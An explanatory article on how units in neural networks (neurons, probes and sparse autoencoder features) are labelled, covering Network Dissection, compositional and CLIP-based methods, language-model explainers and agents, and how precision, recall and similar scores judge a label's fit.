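# How neurons, probes and sparse autoencoder features are labelled, and when a label can be trusted

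## What is a label for a unit, and what does it claim?

A label is a short description, such as "Arabic script", of what makes one small part of a neural network activate. Papers also call it an explanation, a description, an interpretation or a concept. Researchers used to write labels by hand, after looking through the images or sentences that activated the part most strongly. Language models can now write them in bulk. OpenAI's 2023 paper *language models can explain neurons in language models* came with labels by GPT-4 for all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2.

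People act on labels, so a wrong one can do harm. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its neurons is labelled "lung opacity" but activates on hospital-specific markings. A doctor who trusts the label will think the model has detected something in the lung.

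### What counts as a unit

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one entry in such a list. For each input, such as an image or a token (a word or piece of a word), the neuron takes one value, called its activation. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the same small filter slides across the whole image, so a channel yields a grid of values, one per position. Researchers usually reduce this grid to one number by taking its average or maximum.

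A direction is a weighted sum of the entries in a layer. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that some direction represents gender even if no single entry does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why single entries in an embedding can be meaningless. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and undoing the multiplication in the next layer's weights, can change every entry without changing the model's behaviour. This doesn't work in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for entries in such layers.

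To train a linear probe, a researcher starts with a property, such as the past tense, which becomes the label. The researcher collects inputs with and without that property and fits the weights of a direction so that the weighted sum of activations is high when the property is present. An algorithm finds the direction of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature without any list of properties, so somebody must work out a label afterwards.

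All of these fit the definition of a unit in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which allows any function f(x) that takes the network's input and returns a single number. Labelling an image channel therefore has the same form as labelling an SAE feature.

An invented unit, U, in a language model will serve as an example. Its input is a passage of text, and its activation is the highest value it reaches on any token. U activates on 50 of 10,000 passages. Of those, 38 describe a river in flood, two mention a river that isn't flooding, and ten are knitting patterns.

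### Units that have no simple label

U is polysemantic, meaning that it activates for unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a real neuron in an image model that activates for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats polysemanticity as the basic obstacle to labelling neurons in language models.

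The usual explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more properties than a layer has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network stored the two most important and lost the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions in a pentagon, with some interference between them. Any one neuron then helps represent several properties. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings carried over to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) later reported what looked like superposition in real language models, where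 several polysemantic neurons jointly detect a compound such as "social security".

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron activates only on A, the model predicts the next token with certainty in A and splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron activates on both A and B, the model splits its probability equally between two tokens in every context, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition.

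This is why Bricken and colleagues gave up on designing language models with clean neurons and looked for better units after training. An SAE takes the list of activations **a** from a layer and rewrites it as

**a** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a learned direction, and each f is the activation of one feature. The SAE computes f from **a** by a weighted sum, with negative results set to zero. Training punishes two things, the error in rebuilding **a** and the total size of the f values, so that only a few features are active at once. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One of them activated mainly on Arabic script. Nobody would have found it by going through the neurons: the neuron whose activations tracked it best activated for a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic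 only a sliver.

A neat label may still not fit an SAE feature. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a feature as "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept". A bad fit is also more ambiguous for a feature than for a neuron. A neuron is part of the model, so if its label fits badly, the label is at fault. A feature is itself a learned approximation, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, so the fault may lie in the label or in the feature.

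People have no word for what some units represent. A polysemantic unit can at least have a label with an "or" in it, such as "rivers in flood, or knitting patterns". But OpenAI noted that a neuron might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have never named. In image models, a neuron may respond to a visual pattern that nobody can put into words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) compares such concepts to the Dutch "gezelligheid", roughly cosiness in company, which takes a whole phrase to translate, and recommends coining new words for what machines have learned. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real units have a single correct description. If they are right, it makes more sense to ask how well a label fits than whether it is correct.

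### Labelling as a search

To measure how well a label fits, we have to turn its text into something we can compare with f(x). Yan and colleagues treat the label as a second function, c(x), which gives the probability that the concept is present in input x. These probabilities can come from human annotators or another model.

Turning a label's words into a function can require a choice that the words don't settle. For example, the label "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 are included. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, chose to include both, but another team could have chosen differently and reached a different verdict on the same label.

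With both functions in hand, labelling becomes a search:

ĉ = the c in C that maximises sim(f, c), measured on D

C is the set of candidate labels. D is the probing dataset, the inputs on which researchers record the unit's activations. Yan and colleagues show that many well-known methods differ mainly in their choice of the similarity function, sim.

One of the simplest choices is accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and unit agree. For U, let D be the 10,000 passages and C be "water", "rivers" and "rivers in flood". Suppose 400 passages mention water, 80 of those mention a river, and 40 of those describe a flood. "Water" disagrees with U on 370 passages, made up of 360 that mention water but on which U is inactive, and the ten knitting patterns. "Rivers" disagrees on 50 and "rivers in flood" on 14, so "rivers in flood" has the highest accuracy.

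However, the search always returns a label, even when no candidate is good. If "rivers in flood" is removed from C, the search returns "rivers", with an accuracy of 99.5%. A label that never predicted any activation would be just as accurate, since U is inactive on 9,950 passages (which scores avoid this problem is a question for later). The result depends just as much on the dataset. If D had contained no knitting patterns, leaving them out could not have lowered any label's accuracy.

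### Three claims in one label

Suppose a paper now calls U "the river-flood unit". A reader can take three claims from those words:

1. U activates on passages about rivers in flood.
2. U activates on nothing else.
3. The model uses U to deal with floods, for instance to make "evacuated" a likelier next word.

Huang and colleagues separate the claims in a similar way. They test whether a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that the label picks out, which covers the first two claims, and separately test whether the neuron carries the concept through to the model's output. For U, the first claim is nearly true, since it activates on 38 of the 40 flood passages. The second is false, because 12 of its 50 activations are on other passages. The third can't be tested with these counts.

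The first two claims can both fail for the same label. Huang and colleagues examined a GPT-2 neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week". The neuron activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A careful researcher checks whether a label is too narrow or too broad before settling on it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, does this for an SAE feature that activated on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a few lines of Python. The feature also activated on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, so "Python typo" was too narrow. It did not activate on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so "typo" was too broad. It also activated on division by zero and other faults without misspellings, so the researchers settled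 on "errors in code".

None of that bears on the third claim, as the same researchers say. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. It would get the label "full stops" in either case, and only an experiment that changes the neuron's value could show which function it has.

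### Precision and recall, under several names

The first two claims each have a number. Treat the label as a prediction: where the concept is present, the unit should activate. Then

precision = (inputs with the concept on which the unit activates) ÷ (all inputs with the concept)

recall = (inputs with the concept on which the unit activates) ÷ (all inputs on which the unit activates)

A label that is too broad lowers precision, which measures the first claim, and a label that is too narrow lowers recall, which measures the second. Here are five labels for U, assuming that five passages describe the Danube in flood and twelve are knitting patterns.

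| Label | Passages with the concept | U activates on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| rivers | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| rivers in flood | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| the Danube in flood | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| rivers in flood, or knitting patterns | 52 | 48 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

If we judged labels by precision alone, we would choose "the Danube" over "rivers", and if we used only recall, we couldn't tell "water" from "rivers". Real labels often do badly on both measures. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring labels for GPT-2 neurons and found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

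Both numbers depend on the threshold for counting a unit as active. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as active, while Oikarinen and colleagues count only a top fraction, such as the highest 5%. For the Arabic script feature, Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which it activated, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active and 98% of those where its activation exceeded 5. A higher threshold therefore improves the label's recall. It can only lower the precision, because Arabic tokens with weaker activations now count as misses.

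The names "precision" and "recall" cause even more confusion. Many papers treat the *unit* as the predictor, a detector for the concept, which swaps the two terms. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice between the two framings arbitrary and use the definitions above. Yan and colleagues, the same three people, use the opposite definitions in a paper from the same year. Work on SAEs often takes the detector view too. For example, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores each feature as a classifier for a known property of synthetic data. SAE papers also use the terms "specificity" and "sensitivity". Bricken and colleagues define specificity as the context usually being present when the feature is on, and sensitivity as the feature usually being on when the context is present.

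| Quantity | Label as predictor (used here) | Unit as detector | SAE papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with the concept on which the unit activates | precision | recall | sensitivity |
| Share of the unit's activations on which the concept is present | recall | precision | specificity |

(In medical statistics, specificity is something else again: the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

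*A is for Absorption* (2024) treats SAE features as detectors of a word's first letter, and reports high precision and low recall for SAEs that let few features be active at once. A feature for L in such an SAE activates almost only on words that begin with L, but misses many of them. In the terms used here, the label predicts the feature's activation, so precision and recall swap. The label "begins with L" has high recall, but it is too broad and so has low precision.

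The meaning of "sensitivity" has shifted further. *Scaling Monosemanticity* keeps the older meaning but reports that sensitivity was hard to measure, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. Tian and colleagues measure it without using a label. They show a language model some texts that activate a feature, ask it for ten similar ones, and count how many of these activate the feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts. Poor imitation does not seem to be the reason, since blinded human judges found 79% of the generated texts that did not activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Even a perfectly worded label for any of those 82 features would have low precision. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* uses the word more narrowly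 still, to mean whether a feature that is active on a text stays active when someone rephrases it.

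## How is a unit matched to a concept from a fixed list?

The simplest way to search for a label is to draw up a list of candidate concepts in advance. Researchers collect data in which people have marked where each concept occurs, and a program then finds the concept that best fits the unit's activations. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for image models. Most of the later methods in this section solve some problem with its approach.

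### Network Dissection, step by step

Network Dissection labels the channels of convolutional networks. It doesn't reduce a channel's grid of values to one number, because it tests whether the channel activates in the right *place*. There are five steps:

1. Collect images in which every concept has a mask, the set of pixels that show it. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Masks can overlap, so a black pixel on a cat's leg belongs to "cat", "leg" and "black".
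2. Run the images through the network and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Stretch each grid to the size of the concept masks. A late layer may give only 7 × 7 values per image, so the program fills in the pixels between them by interpolation. The pixels above the threshold make up the unit's own mask.
4. Compare the unit's mask with the mask of each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU).
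5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept. If the IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The score in step 4 counts pixels over the whole dataset:

IoU = (pixels in both masks) ÷ (pixels in at least one of the masks)

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 3,000, and the two masks share 400. Then 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels are in at least one mask, and the IoU is 400 ÷ 3,600, or 0.11. The unit counts as a detector, but the label's precision is only 0.13 (400 of 3,000) and its recall is 0.40 (400 of 1,000).

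IoU excludes pixels that are in neither mask, so a label that never predicts activation has an IoU of 0, even though it was 99.5% accurate for the flood unit U.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with crowd workers, who saw 15 highlighted image patches per unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which people had already found a convincing description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the workers accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, where Broden has too few words for the simple patterns that units detect, the figures were 37% and 82%.

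Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in a layer would match something on a list of 1,197 concepts. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, and the network behaves exactly as before if the next layer undoes it. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original units match many more of the listed concepts than random directions in the same layer do.

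### How much does an IoU of 0.04 show?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds these results unimpressive. Even the best published examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. The cut-off of 0.04 has no stated justification, and even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass it. Up to 37 units in ResNet share the label "airplane".

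Bau and colleagues had already partly answered this in their original paper, where they reported that a different cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but not which networks have more. This is a good defence of their main results, which compare networks, but it doesn't show whether the label of a particular unit is right.

For that purpose, an IoU of 0.3 can be a high score. In the example above, the concept covers three times as many pixels as the unit's mask, so the IoU would be only 0.33 even if all 1,000 active pixels fell on the concept. The cut-off of 0.04 is also well above chance. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total, the total is 200,000 and the concept covers 1.5% of it. A unit that activated at random would share about 15 pixels with the concept, for an IoU of 0.004, whereas a unit must share at least 154 to pass. A label that passes is therefore usually more than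 a coincidence, but it can still be a bad description, because up to about 85% of the unit's active pixels may lie outside the concept.

How many units pass depends heavily on the layer. In a small ResNet that classifies scenes, units' best labels had an average IoU of 0.058 in the last block of layers and 0.012 in the block before it (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023, *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*).

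The activation threshold in step 2 also affects which labels units get. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tried values other than 0.5%. They found fewer object detectors with a stricter threshold, and more units with general labels, such as colours and textures, with a looser one. At the usual threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser one the best label for both was "brown".

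### Combining concepts

Often no single concept fits a unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring" but that activates on many kinds of sports fields. The paper's labels can join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Combining the concepts' masks pixel by pixel gives a mask for the whole label, which can be scored by IoU as before.

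Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which can form about 12 billion labels of up to three concepts. That is too many to score individually, so they used beam search, which extends only the most promising labels. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It joins each of these to every concept on the list, scores the roughly 33,000 results, and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this until the labels reach a maximum length.

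With up to ten concepts per label, the average IoU in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet rose from 0.059 to 0.099. For the "bullring" unit, it rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% activated for at least some unrelated things.

The method also works on text. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The concepts were common words and parts of speech. One neuron activated mainly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, which is a crude sign of contradiction.

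A higher IoU for a longer label is weak evidence that the label is better, because the search for longer labels includes all the single concepts, so its best score can't be lower. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared single concepts with three-concept labels in four networks. The longer label had a higher IoU for nearly every unit. They also took the images that contain what the label describes and measured the share in which the unit activates on it. The single concept scored higher on this measure for slightly more than half of the units in three networks and for 38% in the fourth.

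Beam search can also miss the best label, meaning the one with the highest IoU for the given concepts and images. For example, "road AND water" would fit a unit that activates on wet roads, but "road" and "water" each cover so much else that both might rank below the top ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first search guaranteed to find the best label up to a set length. For each unfinished label, the program calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach, and drops the label if it has already found one with an IoU above that limit. The calculation is exact for pixels that belong to only one concept, and uses upper and lower bounds for pixels where concepts overlap. The search takes about as long as an ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of beam-search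 labels were not the best available.

### Doing without masks

People have to draw the masks, which is slow and expensive. INVERT, a method by Bykov and colleagues, only requires a record of which images contain a concept, not where it appears in them. It also works for any unit that gives one number per image, not just convolutional channels.

INVERT scores a concept by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the unit is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it. Suppose a unit's activations are 5 and 2 on two images with dogs, and 3, 1 and 0 on three images without. The dog image has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC for "dog" is 0.83. A unit whose activation was unrelated to dogs would score about 0.5.

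Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output units of image classifiers, where the correct label is the name of the class. In three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, INVERT found the right name for 73–87% of the units and Network Dissection for 19–20%. This comparison put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because its masks were made from rectangles drawn around the objects. On two networks that mark out objects in images, the methods scored the same for one network, and INVERT scored 99% to Network Dissection's 95% for the other.

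AUROC does not account for how common a concept is, so INVERT tends to produce narrow labels. To prevent this, users can set a minimum share of images that the label must cover. For one unit, INVERT's label was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUROC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required at least 1%, the label became roughly "public transport or motor vehicles, but not cars", with an AUROC of 0.82.

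INVERT also tests each label for statistical significance. AUROC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the concept had no connection with the unit's activations. In one example, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels for the same unit had p-values below 0.005. But a low p-value doesn't show which label is best, since both vehicle labels above are statistically significant. The p-value of a single concept also isn't corrected for the number of concepts searched. Bykov and colleagues used 1,473 ImageNet concepts, and about 74 of them would pass at the 0.05 level for a unit that activated at random.

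*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) matches units to words without hand-labelled data. It uses CLIP, a model trained to turn images and texts into vectors so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect first uses these vectors to score how well each word on a list fits each probing image. The list can be long, and Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP-Dissect then records the unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best match the activations.

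The result of that last step depends heavily on the similarity function. Oikarinen and Weng tried to recover the class names of the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50, using those names as the list. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two vectors, gave the right name for 16% of the units, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The function they prefer was right for 95%. It uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most, estimates how likely a word is to fit them, and penalises words that also fit the top images of many other units.

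CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of the network in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. It does less well on hidden layers, where there are no class names to check the labels against. Oikarinen and Weng judged the label a good match for 65.5% of 500 random neurons. The method does not use information about where in the image the unit activates, and it works poorly on subjects that CLIP represents poorly, such as astronomical images.

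### Describing the whole range of activations

Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, and CLIP-Dissect uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of all images accounted for 31%.

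The lower activations that earlier methods neglect can have a different meaning from the highest ones. For example, channel 136 activates most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dogs, but labels from earlier methods cover only the snow.

Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

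where each P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. The label for channel 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image is 90% likely to show a snowmobile and 10% likely to show skis, these two terms contribute 2.78 × 0.9 + 2.60 × 0.1, or about 2.8. To find the weights, the program fits a regression that favours solutions with few concepts. It then builds the final label by adding one concept at a time, and stops at ten or when another concept would barely improve the prediction.

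The weighted sums predicted activations in a late layer of the ResNet-50 with an average correlation of 0.38 on images not used in the fitting, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.12 for Network Dissection's. Some of this advantage may come from using more concepts, since the older labels contain only one. The weighted sums still leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network's performance held up, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the unit's average. The weighted sums scored 0.07, and the best earlier method scored 0.02.

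Other methods divide a unit's activation range into parts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives each of several activation ranges its own AND/OR/NOT label. With five ranges and three concepts in each, a unit's explanation contains 15 concepts, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too hard to understand. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) assigns each concept a range around the unit's average activation on inputs with that concept. The width of the range depends on how much those activations vary. Different concepts can therefore be matched to different parts of the same unit's range.

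### When the right concept is missing

The search always returns a label, so a gap in the list can go unnoticed. INVERT labelled one unit of an ImageNet classifier "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images to the probing dataset, half with random Chinese text printed over them and half with Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99.

The mistaken label "African chameleon" could have hidden a serious flaw. The unit is one of the three with the most weight in the network's decision that an image shows a carton. On a photograph of a carton with a Chinese watermark, it responded only to the watermark.

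Such labels can still pass the cut-off, which is an IoU of 0.04. Bau and colleagues expected that a unit whose concept is absent from Broden "will not score well for interpretability", but "bullring" had an IoU of 0.049 for the unit that detects sports fields. Network Dissection can also miss a unit that has a clear meaning. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit for the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with "chair", so the method might not count it as a detector.

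Combining concepts helps when the list contains concepts that make up the missing one. The label for the sports-field unit grew to include volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, which are obviously related. The link between the terms in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is harder to see. Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that this unit detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't include. Of the 88 units they considered meaningful, 28 had labels whose words had no obvious connection.

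CLIP-Dissect can match a unit to a concept on the list even if none of the images show that concept. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on output units for dog breeds and bird species, using a probing dataset with no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It correctly labelled the little blue heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because both CLIP and the unit respond to them somewhat as they do to herons.

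Labels suffer more when the list lacks the right concept. Oikarinen and Weng measured how close CLIP-Dissect's labels were in meaning to the true class names, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts as the list, 0.53 with 20,000 common words, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. The images and the network were the same each time, so the list accounted for the entire difference.

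La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users add concepts to the list by using a model that can draw a mask for any concept they type in. Users can look at the resulting labels, add or remove concepts, and run the search again. The model's masks work about as well as those drawn by people. For the highest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. However, the model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on the user's list, so if the right concept is missing, its pixels may be assigned to another.

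Somebody also has to think of a missing concept before it can be added to the list. Bykov and colleagues knew to try Chinese watermarks because earlier research had found that ImageNet models rely on them.

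## How do language models write labels?

A language model can label a unit without a list of candidate concepts. Researchers show the model, called the explainer, some inputs that activate the unit, and it writes its own label. It can produce the label "Chinese text" even if nobody thought of that concept beforehand, as long as those inputs include some Chinese text.

### From examples to a phrase

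Most current methods are based on one that OpenAI published in 2023. Its researchers ran tens of thousands of short text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 a few of the excerpts that activated it most strongly. The prompt listed each token on its own line with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 answered with a short phrase, which served as the neuron's label.

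Most of these labels were poor. OpenAI scored them by having GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its label alone (the next section explains how). Of the 307,200 labels, a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

The prompt format may have been part of the problem, since a sentence with a number after every word is hard to follow. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) instead left the text intact and put brackets around the strongly activating tokens, and the explainer's labels scored higher.

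In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) also use marked text to label SAE features. They run ten million tokens through the model and record every feature's activations. For each feature, they give 40 snippets of 32 tokens each to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. Each snippet has marks around the activating tokens and is followed by a list of their activations. They prompt the explainer to describe briefly what the snippets have in common, and they include some solved examples. In one example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

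Paulo and colleagues give a real example of a feature that activated on snippets including "will contractively return", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these often indicate a return or a reversal. A person would probably have written "going back". The explainer's label fits the pattern but is too broad, since "directional movement" also covers going forward. It also mentions only prepositions and verbs, although "return" is a noun in "a return of responsibility".

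### Which examples to show

An explainer describes what its examples share, so it is unlikely to mention anything they leave out. Suppose the 20 passages that activate unit U most strongly all describe floods, but a fifth of all the passages that activate U are knitting patterns. An explainer that gets only those 20 passages is unlikely to mention knitting patterns.

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the strongest examples with labels written from the whole range of activations. One feature in Google's model Gemma 2 9B shows what the strongest examples can miss. When the explainer saw only those, it described a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Its label from the whole range also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the heroine of a television series. A second model then used each label to tell snippets that activate the feature from snippets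 that don't. It was right 74% of the time with the first label and 93% with the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The examples suggest that "words that begin with 'buff'" would be a simpler label, but the explainer didn't propose it in either case.

However, weak activations can also hide a clear pattern. Another feature activates most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers. The label written from the strongest examples described this pattern and was 89% accurate in the same test. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which was only 54% accurate.

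Over more than 500 features, the median accuracy was 72% for labels from the strongest examples and 74% for labels from the whole range. For some features the difference was large, and either kind of label could be the more accurate one. Labels from the strongest examples tended to be too narrow. They were better at ruling out snippets on which the feature was inactive, but their accuracy fell faster as the feature's activations got weaker.

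Median accuracy rose from 71% with ten examples to 74% with 40, but did not improve further with 60 (73%). Having the explainer reason step by step made no significant difference.

Some features have no examples of text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features on ten million tokens, split into 256-token pieces, and 15% of the features never activated. That share fell to 1% when they switched to a text collection closer to the SAE's training data.

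### Writing many labels and keeping the best

The same explainer can write very different labels for one unit. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Its strongest excerpts include a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, and sentences in Russian and Italian. Of five labels for this neuron, four had simulation scores between 0.01 and 0.28. One of these was about "stability, reliability" and another about technical information. The fifth label, which scored 0.86, listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB". The letters "ab" occur in all four excerpts: in "ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and the Russian "наборов" (as the Cyrillic "аб").

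Choi and colleagues therefore write k labels for each neuron and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-k selection. They vary the number of examples and the solved problem in the prompt to make the labels differ more. To score a label, they use the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly in text the explainer hasn't seen, plus five random excerpts. The average score of the best label rises quickly over the first few attempts and then levels off.

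They also had the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned it on the best ones. Fifty labels from the fine-tuned model were then as good as about 150 from the original. With k = 25, they labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for about 4.6 cents each, including scoring.

These labels scored slightly higher than a human expert's. On 100 neurons, the explainer averaged 0.61 and the expert, who could revise each label after seeing its score, averaged 0.55. The model that predicted the activations may have favoured the explainer's labels, because Choi and colleagues had trained it on similar ones. With a model that had no such training, the averages were closer, at 0.38 for the explainer and 0.34 for the expert. Paulo and colleagues, who didn't select the best of many labels, found the opposite on 100 SAE features, where the median simulation score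 was 0.36 for human labels and 0.29 for those of Llama 3.1 70B.

Choosing the best-scoring label can't capture behaviour that every candidate label misses. All the candidates for a neuron are based on the examples that activate it most strongly, and those examples also dominate the scoring. Choi and colleagues noticed "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

### Testing a label on new inputs

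A researcher who suspects that a label is wrong can write an input to test it. OpenAI automated this in 2023. It had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples to its own labels, ran them through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 use the activations to revise the labels, which raised their scores.

An agent can repeat the cycle many times and choose each test itself. MAIA, a system from 2024, does this for image models. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gets a question, such as what a certain neuron activates for, and tools for making and editing images. GPT-4V proposes images, receives the neuron's activations and uses them to plan the next experiment. For example, if a neuron activated on photographs of dogs on grass, an agent could try one image of a dog on sand and another of grass with no dog.

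In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that labels SAE features in language models, using GPT-5 for every role. The agent starts from the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes four possible labels. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right, and receives the actual activation. It then accepts the label, rejects it, refines it or tries another text. When the tests end, it combines the accepted labels into one description, which can have several parts if the feature is polysemantic.

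The agent was compared with Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts labels for the features of many SAEs. Neuronpedia's label for one feature described English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". For another feature, whose label mentioned locks in multithreaded programs, the agent found that code in several programming languages activated the feature but the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not.

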